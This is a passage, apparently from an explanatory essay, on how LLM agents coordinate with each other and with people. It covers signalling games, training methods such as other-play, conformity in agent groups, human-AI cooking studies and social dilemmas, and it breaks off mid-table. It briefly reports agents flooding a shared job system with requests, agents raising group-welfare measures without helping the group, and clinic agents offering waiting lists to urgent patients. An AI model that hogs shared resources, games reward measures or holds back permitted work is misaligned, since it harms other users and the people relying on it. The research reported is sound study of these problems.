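GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to imagine a convention that its partner would share. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower at medium and high effort than at low, but the differences could be due to chance.

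Newer and larger models removed the wall more often when they reasoned longer, though the size of the effect varied greatly.

| Model, playing Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a more capable successor to GPT-5.2, but it removed the wall far less often. A builder can't assume that the next version of a model will be a safer partner for unfamiliar agents, and has to test each version and each setting.

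### Where labels help

An agent that ignored all labels would also lose useful information. Tiny Hanabi is another two-player game in which the opening move can signal a hidden card. Hayler and colleagues adapted it so that two codes each scored 10 points and a safe move scored 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because they shared knowledge of the labels' order and almost all of them independently used it to pair move A with card 1 and move C with card 2.

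In the original version of the game, the only code that reliably earns 10 points pairs A with card 2. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet, and the average score for programs by different models fell to 6.48. Models also split in a lever game in which one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another carried a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both partners had chosen it, but Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

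Hayler and colleagues tested whether such failures persist in a richer game, using a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. This version had three colours and three ranks instead of the usual five of each, so the maximum score was 9. Players had three hint tokens, and one wrongly played card ended the game with a score of 0. Agents trained specifically for the game by another method average 7.7 points, and the LLM agents scored well below that.

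Most of their failures came from conventions that one player assumed and the other did not follow. Experienced players often hint only at cards that are worth playing. A partner who knows this convention will play a hinted card without knowing exactly what it is. If the player giving the hint only meant to share a fact about the card, playing it may end the game.

Hayler and colleagues also cite an earlier test on the full 25-point game, in which the strongest LLM agents averaged around 15 points. Experienced human players score above 20, and the best specially trained agents score above 24. The LLM agents had programs to help with the deductions and kept their points even if they lost all their lives. When different models played together in that test, scores rose with model strength, so the lack of a clear trend in Cat & Dog may not carry over to longer games.

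### Training agents not to rely on labels

Other-play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, removes arbitrary codes by making them fail during training. In ordinary self-play, any code will do because the agent controls both sides. In other-play, the training program first lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of swapping labels that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. It then pairs the agent with a copy whose labels it has swapped at random. The agent looks for

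$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, including the one that changes nothing, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the swap.

In Cat & Dog, the words "cat" and "dog" can change places without affecting the game. An agent that signals will therefore meet a partner using the same code half the time and the opposite code the other half, so its average reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-10) = 0$. Removing the wall gives a reward of 5 under either labelling, so other-play chooses it. Hu and colleagues prove that if both designers use other-play, neither can gain by switching to another method, and no other stable pair of methods gives a higher reward.

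The proof assumes that actions and states have no meaningful labels, which is rarely true for LLM agents because they receive everything in words. The training program also needs a list of the symmetries. In the adapted Tiny Hanabi, other-play would get the safe 8 points, while the LLM-written programs got close to 10.

Off-belief learning, which a group including some of the same researchers published in 2021, instead changes what the receiver assumes. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as though the partner had chosen them at random. Suppose Bob sees that the light is on. If Alice had acted at random, the light would be equally likely for a cat and a dog, so a guess would earn 0 on average and Bob does better to decline and take 0.5. If he sees the animal, he can guess safely. Given how Bob will respond, turning on the light earns 0.5 points, ending the game earns 1, and removing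 the wall earns 5. Both players arrive at the safe strategy without having to list any symmetries.

The drawback is that the agent also ignores codes that it and its partner have established. When a game lasts several rounds, a pair can learn a code by trying one and seeing whether it works, but an agent that treats its partner's past signals as random will never use that code.

### Agreeing on written principles

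Other-play and off-belief learning train agents over many rounds of play, but an LLM agent often faces a task it hasn't been trained on. Hayler and colleagues therefore propose that developers share a short text about how to coordinate, called a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to their agents' prompts. In their handwritten version, they instruct agents to avoid any action that relies on a signalling code when another code would work equally well, or on a division of roles that the players could just as well swap.

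This was enough in Cat & Dog, where four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) scored exactly 5 in every pairing when given the principles. Without them, pairs of different models averaged about 2.9. Hayler and colleagues also gave the agents worked examples of good coordination from three other games, and conclude that these did substantially worse than the principles. However, the published scores for pairs of different models given examples average 4.8. Some pairings given examples had negative scores, so the examples were less reliable than the principles, but five games per pairing is too few to tell how much worse they were overall.

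The principles had more mixed effects in other games, where most tests of these agents paired two copies of one model. The principles lowered the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They did not help in the reduced version of Hanabi. Programs written under the principles did clearly better only in Cat & Dog and the lever game with the arrow.

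The principles can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game related to Cat & Dog, a wrong guess reveals the right code for the rest of the game. A pair that guesses right in the first round can earn 100 points in total. A pair that guesses wrong loses 10 points but can still finish with 80 by succeeding in the other nine rounds. The safe option earns only 5 points a round. Without the principles, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the principles, both models played safe in every round and scored 50.

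Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to look for better principles. The search repeatedly rewrote the text and kept the versions that made independently written programs more compatible in two of the games. The resulting text was about a third as long as the handwritten one. Its advice is to choose actions that make sense under several readings a partner might have, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the handwritten version did, but gains between different models were modest.

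All this assumes that independent developers will adopt the same written principles. In Cat & Dog, an agent that follows them still gets some protection if its partner doesn't. An Alice who follows them removes the wall and gets 5 points with any sensible Bob. A Bob who follows them declines to guess when he sees only the light, so the pair gets 0.5 instead of risking −10. But in the original lever game, an agent that picks the 0.9 lever scores nothing with a partner that never chooses it. Developers would need to know who else has adopted the principles, or at least which kinds of task are safe with a partner that hasn't.

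### When identical agents have to act differently

Agents sometimes need to take different roles. In 2024, Jakob Foerster, one of the Oxford researchers, shared a video of two Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to give way. Giving way works well with human drivers, who tend to go ahead, but two cars that follow the same rule can block each other.

Hayler and colleagues turned this into a bridge game. Two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, and they lose 1,000 points if it does. One of them has to go ahead, and it doesn't matter which. Under the handwritten principles, agents should avoid roles that could be swapped, so each may wait for the other. With the principles, the failure rate for copies of Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 14% to 30%. Their average score still improved from −150 to −16, because waiting loses far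 fewer points than falling.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of one model coordinate in a single round without communicating. They told each agent that the others ran on the same model, then compared the agents' payoffs with those of a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a mixed equilibrium, the players choose at random with fixed probabilities.

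One of their games resembles Ana and Ben's quarrel over mornings and afternoons. Suppose meeting in the morning is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, meeting in the afternoon is worth 2 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and choosing different times is worth nothing. If Ben's assistant picks the morning with probability $q$, Ana's can expect $3q$ from the morning and $2(1-q)$ from the afternoon. It is willing to choose at random only if these are equal:

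$$3q = 2(1-q), \quad q = 0.4, \quad 3q = 1.2$$

By the same reasoning, Ana's assistant picks the morning with probability 0.6, and Ben's also averages 1.2 points. The two meet only 48% of the time, so each averages less than the 2 points it would get by always giving way to the other. If both chose the morning, Ana's would get 3 points and Ben's would get 2.

Sinishaw and colleagues scored results on a scale where 0 is the payoff at the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best joint result and −1 is the worst joint result. Of the 13 models they tested, two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. The 11 smaller open-weight models often did well when both players needed to choose the same action, but struggled when the players needed to choose different ones. Three of them scored below −0.5 in the game that rewarded different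 choices.

We would expect this from copies that reason alike. Two copies of a model that always picks the same option in the same situation will always collide, while copies that choose independently at random will collide some of the time and cannot do better than equilibrium. The commercial models' high scores therefore suggest that their copies used some difference between them to choose different options. Sinishaw and colleagues queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, so the copies could have avoided collisions with a rule as simple as giving Player 1 the first option.

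Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues also divided four to six agents into two teams, using only the open-weight models because the commercial ones would have cost too much. With three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below equilibrium in nearly every game. The results are therefore weak evidence of how leading models would do in teams.

### Uniform behaviour in larger groups

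In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, so two agents picked at random would both have chosen it about 35% of the time. People would probably differ more because they bring different experience to the task, while copies of a model differ only in their context and the software around them.

Anthropic saw the same uniformity elsewhere. Agents that could write fiction on any subject repeatedly submitted a story called "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

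Such behaviour is more serious when the agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each found that sending requests more often might get its own jobs accepted, and they soon ran programs that sent 30 requests a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, though it notes that this depends on their instructions and willingness to cooperate. To avoid clashes over names and turns, a designer can make the agents different. If an ordinary program adds a random six-digit number to each of 30 branch names, the chance that any two match is about 0.04%. Two robots at a narrow passage could each toss a coin every turn and advance on heads. Exactly one advances on half of the turns, so it takes two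 turns on average for one to go first. Coin tosses suit a passage where a failed attempt only wastes a moment, but at the collapsing bridge a fixed rule, such as letting the lower serial number go first, would be safer.

### Following the majority

Agents that can see each other's choices and revise their own may settle on a convention without anyone proposing it. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. Most models followed the majority even though, according to the news site ScienceAlert, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to conform.

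The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion closely fitted

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

for nine of the ten models. Here $m$ is the lead of the first opinion, as a share of the group, and $\beta$ is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. The same formula describes how atoms align in a simple model of a magnet.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so that $m = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 1, the next agent chooses that opinion with probability 0.60, the same as the current split, so the majority does not grow. If $\beta$ is 3.75, the probability is 0.82 and the majority soon grows.

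Complete agreement needs a stronger majority force in a larger group, because a single dissenter prevents it. Even when everyone agrees, each choice has a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$ of going against the majority, so a group of $N$ has about $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at a time. This number drops below one when $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. But most models' majority force weakened as the group grew, so above a certain size, agreement would take impractically long.

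De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though only one GPT-4 Turbo run had 1,000 agents. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, but the models date from 2024 or earlier. More capable models generally had higher limits, so these figures are probably too low for current models.

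The cause of the limit is uncertain. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that agents misread weak majorities in long lists. In its tests, agents recognised a 75% majority at every group size, but became worse at detecting small leads as the list grew. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in simple counting tasks when they varied the length, and attribute the weakening to the social setting described in the prompt. Showing agents a tally instead of a list would help decide between these explanations and might raise the limit.

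A group's size can also affect which option it chooses. According to Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) found that groups running the same model on the same task can reach opposite outcomes just because one is bigger. A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to what a thousand will do.

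De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but don't show that agents can already work together on complex tasks. His agents had no work to divide, no private information to share and no wrong answer to avoid. In the hidden-profile problems, the facts that everyone knows point to the worse candidate, so an agent that follows the majority will help the group choose badly. Agents that divide work by copying the most popular choice will all pick the same task.

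Conformity can also make mistakes hard to undo. A group of coding agents might keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the program. De Marzo says that in later work, groups of individually well-behaved agents settled into harmful shared behaviour through conformity alone, and that removing the conditions that caused the shift did not simply reverse it.

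## Working with people

Ana's assistant has to cooperate with Ana as well as with Ben's assistant. Two developers can add the same principles to their agents' prompts, but they can't control how Ana behaves in this way. She may ask for "a quick chat with Ben next week" without mentioning that she would hate a Friday, and may only realise it when the assistant suggests one. She has other work, so she skims the assistant's messages and takes an hour to reply, whereas another agent would take seconds. She also has habits that a copy of the assistant would not share, such as keeping her mornings free for writing. Because it is her calendar, she can cancel anything the assistant arranges, even if it makes sense.

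Researchers measured some of these difficulties before LLM agents existed, using a cooking game in which the players cannot talk.

### Agents that cooked well only with each other

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The game has five kitchens that pose different problems. In one, the cooks easily block each other, and in another, neither can finish a soup alone.

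Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues point out that an opponent's mistake in such a game can only help the agent, while a partner's mistake in a cooperative task hurts both. In their example, an agent picks a path that leads to 8 points if its human partner then makes the best move. The partner makes the other move, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst result available.

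Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained only with other agents to an agent trained with a model of a human. To build the model, they recorded between 12 and 17 games between people in each kitchen and trained a program to imitate the players in half of them. They trained a second imitator on the other half and used it to stand in for a person during testing. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model scored better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

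Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people learned to work around their partner's habits and the stand-in could not.

Those habits could be very rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only the top one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. A planning program did badly partly because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible, and people were much slower.

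### Practising with many kinds of partner

Recording human games takes time and money. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead used a varied set of artificial partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately in self-play, so that each developed its own habits, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise. They kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. Then they trained a new agent with all 96 versions. These partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

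The weaker versions turned out to be essential, as the average number of soups delivered in a game shows.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained only with the finished versions |
|---|---|---|
| Program imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

One reason may be that people stand still for much of a game, which an agent rarely sees if it practises only with experts. Training with more partners also helped, though the gain beyond 32 was small. Deliveries with the program that imitated people rose from 8.4 with 4 training partners to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

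Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with a changing series of partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a human model, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. But that human model had learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, so the result shows only that training with varied partners worked better than training with a model built from a small amount of human data.

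*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to handle deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, though the evidence for the difference was modest (p = 0.045).

All these agents worked under a fixed scoring rule. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes what happens when a person wants something other than points. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a person who disliked onions gathered only tomatoes. The fictitious co-play agent added onions anyway, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but all of them had played to earn points.

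### What LLM agents changed

A person can give an LLM agent instructions in words, such as telling it to leave out the onions. The agent also starts with a lot of knowledge about how people usually behave, so it doesn't have to learn everything from practice games. But the person now sets the goal, and people often don't state everything they want.

In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking questions helps agents with programming. The agents had to write a function of up to 50 lines from a description that omitted details, such as what to do in unusual cases. GPT-4o succeeded in 16.2% of the tasks when it had to respond at once, and in 40.4% when it had up to ten rounds to ask questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 6.9% to 22.4%. The answers to their questions came from another language model that could see the correct code, so they were probably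 better than most people's would be.

### When to ask, act, report or hand over

Questions take up a person's time, so the agent has to weigh that time against the consequences of guessing wrong. Suppose Ana's assistant has to arrange her chat with Ben, and she hasn't said whether she wants a video call or a visit to his office. Answering a question takes her 2 minutes. If the assistant guesses wrong and she finds out on the day, she loses 60 minutes.

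The assistant could also act and then report what it did. Suppose she needs half a minute to read the report, notices a mistake 90% of the time, and needs 5 minutes to correct it. If the assistant's guess is right with probability $p$, the expected costs in minutes are

$$\text{ask: } 2, \qquad \text{act silently: } 60(1-p), \qquad \text{act and report: } 0.5 + (1-p)(0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 60)$$

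The last formula simplifies to $0.5 + 10.5(1-p)$.

| Chance that the guess is right | Ask | Act silently | Act and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 12.0 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 99.5% | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, the assistant should ask when it is less than about 86% sure, act silently when it is more than 99% sure, and act and report in between. If it can't undo the action, such as buying a non-refundable train ticket, a report comes too late, so it should ask unless it is at least 97% sure.

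The drawbacks of asking depend on timing. A question disrupts Ana more during a presentation than over coffee, and if she is asleep, Ben's last free hour may be gone before she answers. The assistant also needs to estimate its own accuracy realistically. If it estimates a 99.5% chance of being right but is right only 80% of the time, it will act without asking, and Ana will lose 12 minutes on average.

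The assistant should leave some decisions to Ana, however confident it is. If she has told it never to accept evening meetings, it should ask her before accepting one, even if it strongly suspects she would agree. If Ben can only meet during her daughter's school play, Ana should choose between the meeting and the play. When the assistant hands a decision back, it should tell her what it has tried and which options remain, so she doesn't have to start again.

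Agents can also be too reluctant to act. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated a fully booked clinic where every caller had their own agent. To book an urgent patient in time, an agent had to move someone's routine appointment and find that person a new one. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 often offered a waiting-list place or self-care advice instead. This happened to 53% of the patients who gave all the relevant facts in one call but still missed their deadline.

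Clearer instructions raised the share of cases in which both patients got suitable appointments from 65.3% to 91.8%. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book a same-day visit, to use information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call.

### Training for the whole conversation

Developers usually train language models on how good each single reply looks. A clarifying question does badly by that standard because it leaves the task unfinished. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what it leads to. A second language model plays the user, continues the conversation for a few turns, and shows how well things turn out. The reward for a reply $m$ is

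$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f)\big]$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $f$ is a simulated continuation, and the average runs over several continuations. $R^*$ scores the conversation as a whole. It adds a score for the finished task to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between better replies and extra computing cost.

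With simulated users, the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B did 18.5% better on the tasks, in relative terms, than the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. The absolute gains were small. For example, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model with 201 people, who wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original, and more of them rated their document as very good (56.9%, compared with 39.3%). People spent the most time with the prompted model, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." But everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with their assistant, which may have favoured a model trained for long conversations, and people who only want a quick answer might have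 rated it differently.

A test on short questions, some of them ambiguous, shows what the training changed.

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with CollabLLM training | 53% | 28% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If half of them are, the trained model saves its users work overall as long as guessing at an ambiguous request creates at least one and a half times as much work for them as answering a question. If only one request in ten is ambiguous, guessing has to create more than five times as much work, because most of the extra questions are unnecessary.

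*SWEET-RL* addresses the related problem of working out which messages made a conversation succeed or fail. A conversation about a program may take ten rounds, and the outcome doesn't show which messages made the difference. Zhou and colleagues train a second model, the critic, to rate each message. The critic has access to the correct program, but the agent doesn't, so the critic can identify questions about things that matter. It learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. The agent then drafts 16 messages at each turn, the critic ranks them, and training makes the agent more likely to write messages like those in the top half.

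Using a critic that could see the correct program raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.4% to 40.4%, level with GPT-4o. A common method that compares whole conversations reached 34.4%. When the critic could not see the correct program, the rate was 31.2%, so just over half of the gain came from that information. The score depended only on the finished program, so unnecessary questions did not lower it as long as the agent stayed within ten rounds.

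### What simulated users leave untested

Both methods learned from simulated users, and *SWEET-RL* had no real users in its tests either. Its simulated programmer could see the finished function, so its goal was clear from the start and never changed, whereas real people often work out what they want by reacting to a draft.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how closely such simulations resemble people. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks. The researchers scored 31 language models from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched these people. The score combines how the customers write, when they give information, how they react to errors, how often the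 agent succeeds and how they rate the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when different groups of people were compared with each other.

The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure, and changed course when the agent made a mistake instead of objecting as people would. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. GPT-4o-mini, which played the users in CollabLLM's training, scored 72.1, but Wu and colleagues gave it their own instructions, so it may have behaved differently in that training.

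An agent trained with such patient users could learn that questions are cheap. Ana might answer the first two and ignore the third.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so developers cannot correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users were least like speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent could do well in testing and still serve these customers badly.

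### When both sides can act

In the original τ-bench, only the agent can change the environment. But users often have to do part of the work themselves, such as restarting a phone that the agent cannot reach. A later version, τ²-bench, lets the simulated user act on the shared environment too. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the simulated user then controls some of the actions as well as the flow of information. When a task fails, the simulated user may therefore be the cause.

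Collaborative Gym is another test environment with a shared workspace. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) used it to run 1,482 sessions in which simulated people and agents analysed scientific data together. Adding collaborators could make a team perform worse when members had no set responsibilities. Teams did better with a shared memory and a rule requiring a particular member to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three. A language model can give approval almost instantly, but the same rule could slow down a team that has to wait for a busy person.

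Giving each person their own agent has a similar drawback. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, groups of 4 to 16 scripted users shared a food order or split the price of a booking, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent for the whole group fulfilled this request about twice as often as a team with one agent per user.

Studies of real people working with several agents are still rare. According to *Pairit* (2026), which introduces a platform for running them, researchers have had to write custom software for each new study design. In one recent example, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist and a team of agents ran real X-ray experiments while the scientist's objectives changed. About half of all decisions drew on another participant's input, and between 59% and 68% of corrections involved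 more than one participant. The scientist contributed substantially to both. These figures show that the work was shared, but not whether the scientist would have done better with a single agent.

### When a pair beats the better of the two

Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis 60% of the time, a model 90%, and the two together 80%. The model helps the doctor, but patients would be better off with the model alone. A study that compares the pair only with the doctor would not show this.

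*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, human-AI pairs scored lower than whichever partner did better alone, with a Hedges' $g$ of −0.23. Hedges' $g$ is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

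Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Comparison | Number of results | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
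| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Pairs still trail the better of the two working alone by at least as much as in 2024, so improved models have not yet made pairs better than their stronger member. But fewer than one result in ten came from an experiment that also tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. Comparing the pair with whichever side scored higher also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because some of those high scores are due to luck. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it were probably out of date when it appeared.

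An average score also leaves out some reasons to involve a person. Researchers choose the measure of success before the experiment, but Ana decides what counts as a good meeting time. An assistant working alone could quickly find a free hour but book it on the Friday she would hate.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this, but dividing a task this way takes little effort to try. For example, Ana's assistant could find the hours when she and Ben are both free, and Ana could choose one.

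## Making cooperation hold when interests differ

Suppose Ana and Ben work for different firms, and each wants every meeting at the time most convenient for them. Each user's assistant can either list all of that user's free hours or hide the inconvenient ones. If both assistants list everything, they find a slot that suits both users fairly well. If only one hides hours, its user gets a favourite slot that is less convenient for the other. If both hide hours, they can barely find a slot. The table gives Ana's points first and Ben's second.

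| | Ben's assistant lists everything | Ben's assistant hides hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant lists everything | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's assistant hides hours | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, and it has the same structure as the urgent mark on office meetings. Listing everything is cooperating, and hiding hours is defecting. Defecting is dominant because it gives an assistant a better result whatever the other does. Both assistants therefore defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

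Talking doesn't change these numbers. Clearer messages helped in the maze games because both agents wanted the same route. Here, each assistant gains by breaking its promise to list everything, even if the two understand each other perfectly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other remedies that fail for the same reason. If Ana's assistant commits to a choice first and shows it, Ben's still does better by defecting. If a neutral party recommends that both cooperate, each gains by ignoring the advice.

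### Making defection unprofitable

One solution is for the assistants to meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each meeting there is a probability $\delta$ of another one. Both assistants follow a grim-trigger strategy, which means that they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. An assistant that keeps cooperating can expect 3 points a meeting. One that defects gets 5 points now and 1 point at every later meeting. Cooperating is at least as good if

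$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying by $1-\delta$ gives $3 \geq 5 - 4\delta$, or $\delta \geq 0.5$. If $\delta$ is 0.8, cooperating earns 15 points on average and defecting earns 9. If $\delta$ is 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting earns 5.25. The calculation is the same if the meetings are certain to continue and $\delta$ is instead a discount factor on later points.

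The assistants must not know which meeting is the last. If they did, both would defect in it, because there would be no later cooperation to lose. Cooperating in the meeting before it would then gain them nothing, so they would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting.

A contract can work in a single meeting. Suppose a defector has to pay the other party $t$ points. If Ben's assistant cooperates, Ana's gets 3 by cooperating and $5-t$ by defecting, so cooperating is better if $t > 2$. If Ben's assistant defects, Ana's gets $t$ by cooperating and 1 by defecting (the two payments cancel out), so cooperating is better if $t > 1$. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant, and neither side has to pay if both cooperate.

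### Changing the agents instead

Repetition and contracts change the rules under which agents meet, but a developer can also change the agents' goals. Suppose Ana's assistant counts each of Ben's points as worth $w$ of Ana's. With a cooperative partner, it values cooperation at $3 + 3w$ and defection at 5, so it cooperates if $w$ is more than two-thirds. Above that level it also cooperates with a partner that defects, so a selfish assistant could score 5 points at every meeting while Ana gets 0.

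Developers have tried to produce such agents by prompting models to adopt a prosocial character and by fine-tuning them on moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues object that both methods rely on users and model providers choosing to apply them. For example, Ana's firm can train its own assistant to be considerate but has no control over how Ben's is trained.

Agents rewarded for looking after the group may exploit the reward. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that, in a study by Gallego, agents cooperated more when they received four measures of how the group was doing instead of a single reward. But some agents found ways to raise the measures without making the group better off.

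*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of what LLM agents do without such help. Five agents running on the same model share a resource and decide each month how much to take. If the stock starts at 100 units and whatever remains doubles each month, up to 100, the agents can take 10 units each month indefinitely. Taking 20 each would leave nothing to regrow. Only the largest and most powerful models ever kept the resource going, and the best did so in less than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success.

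Some of these collapses may have occurred because agents didn't foresee the consequences of taking too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes prompting each agent with how much everyone can take before the resource shrinks. This helps an agent that overlooked the consequences, but one that understands them may still prefer to take more and let the others hold back. Researchers still use GovSim, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but the 2024 scores are weak evidence about current models.

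### Do models that reason more cooperate less?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models that reason longer cooperate less, which suggests that poor foresight is not the only cause of collapse. They compared models with and without explicit reasoning, playing each game 100 times. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally. A contributor gets back only half of what it puts in, so each player earns more by keeping its money, whatever the others do.

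| Model | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma | Contributes in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
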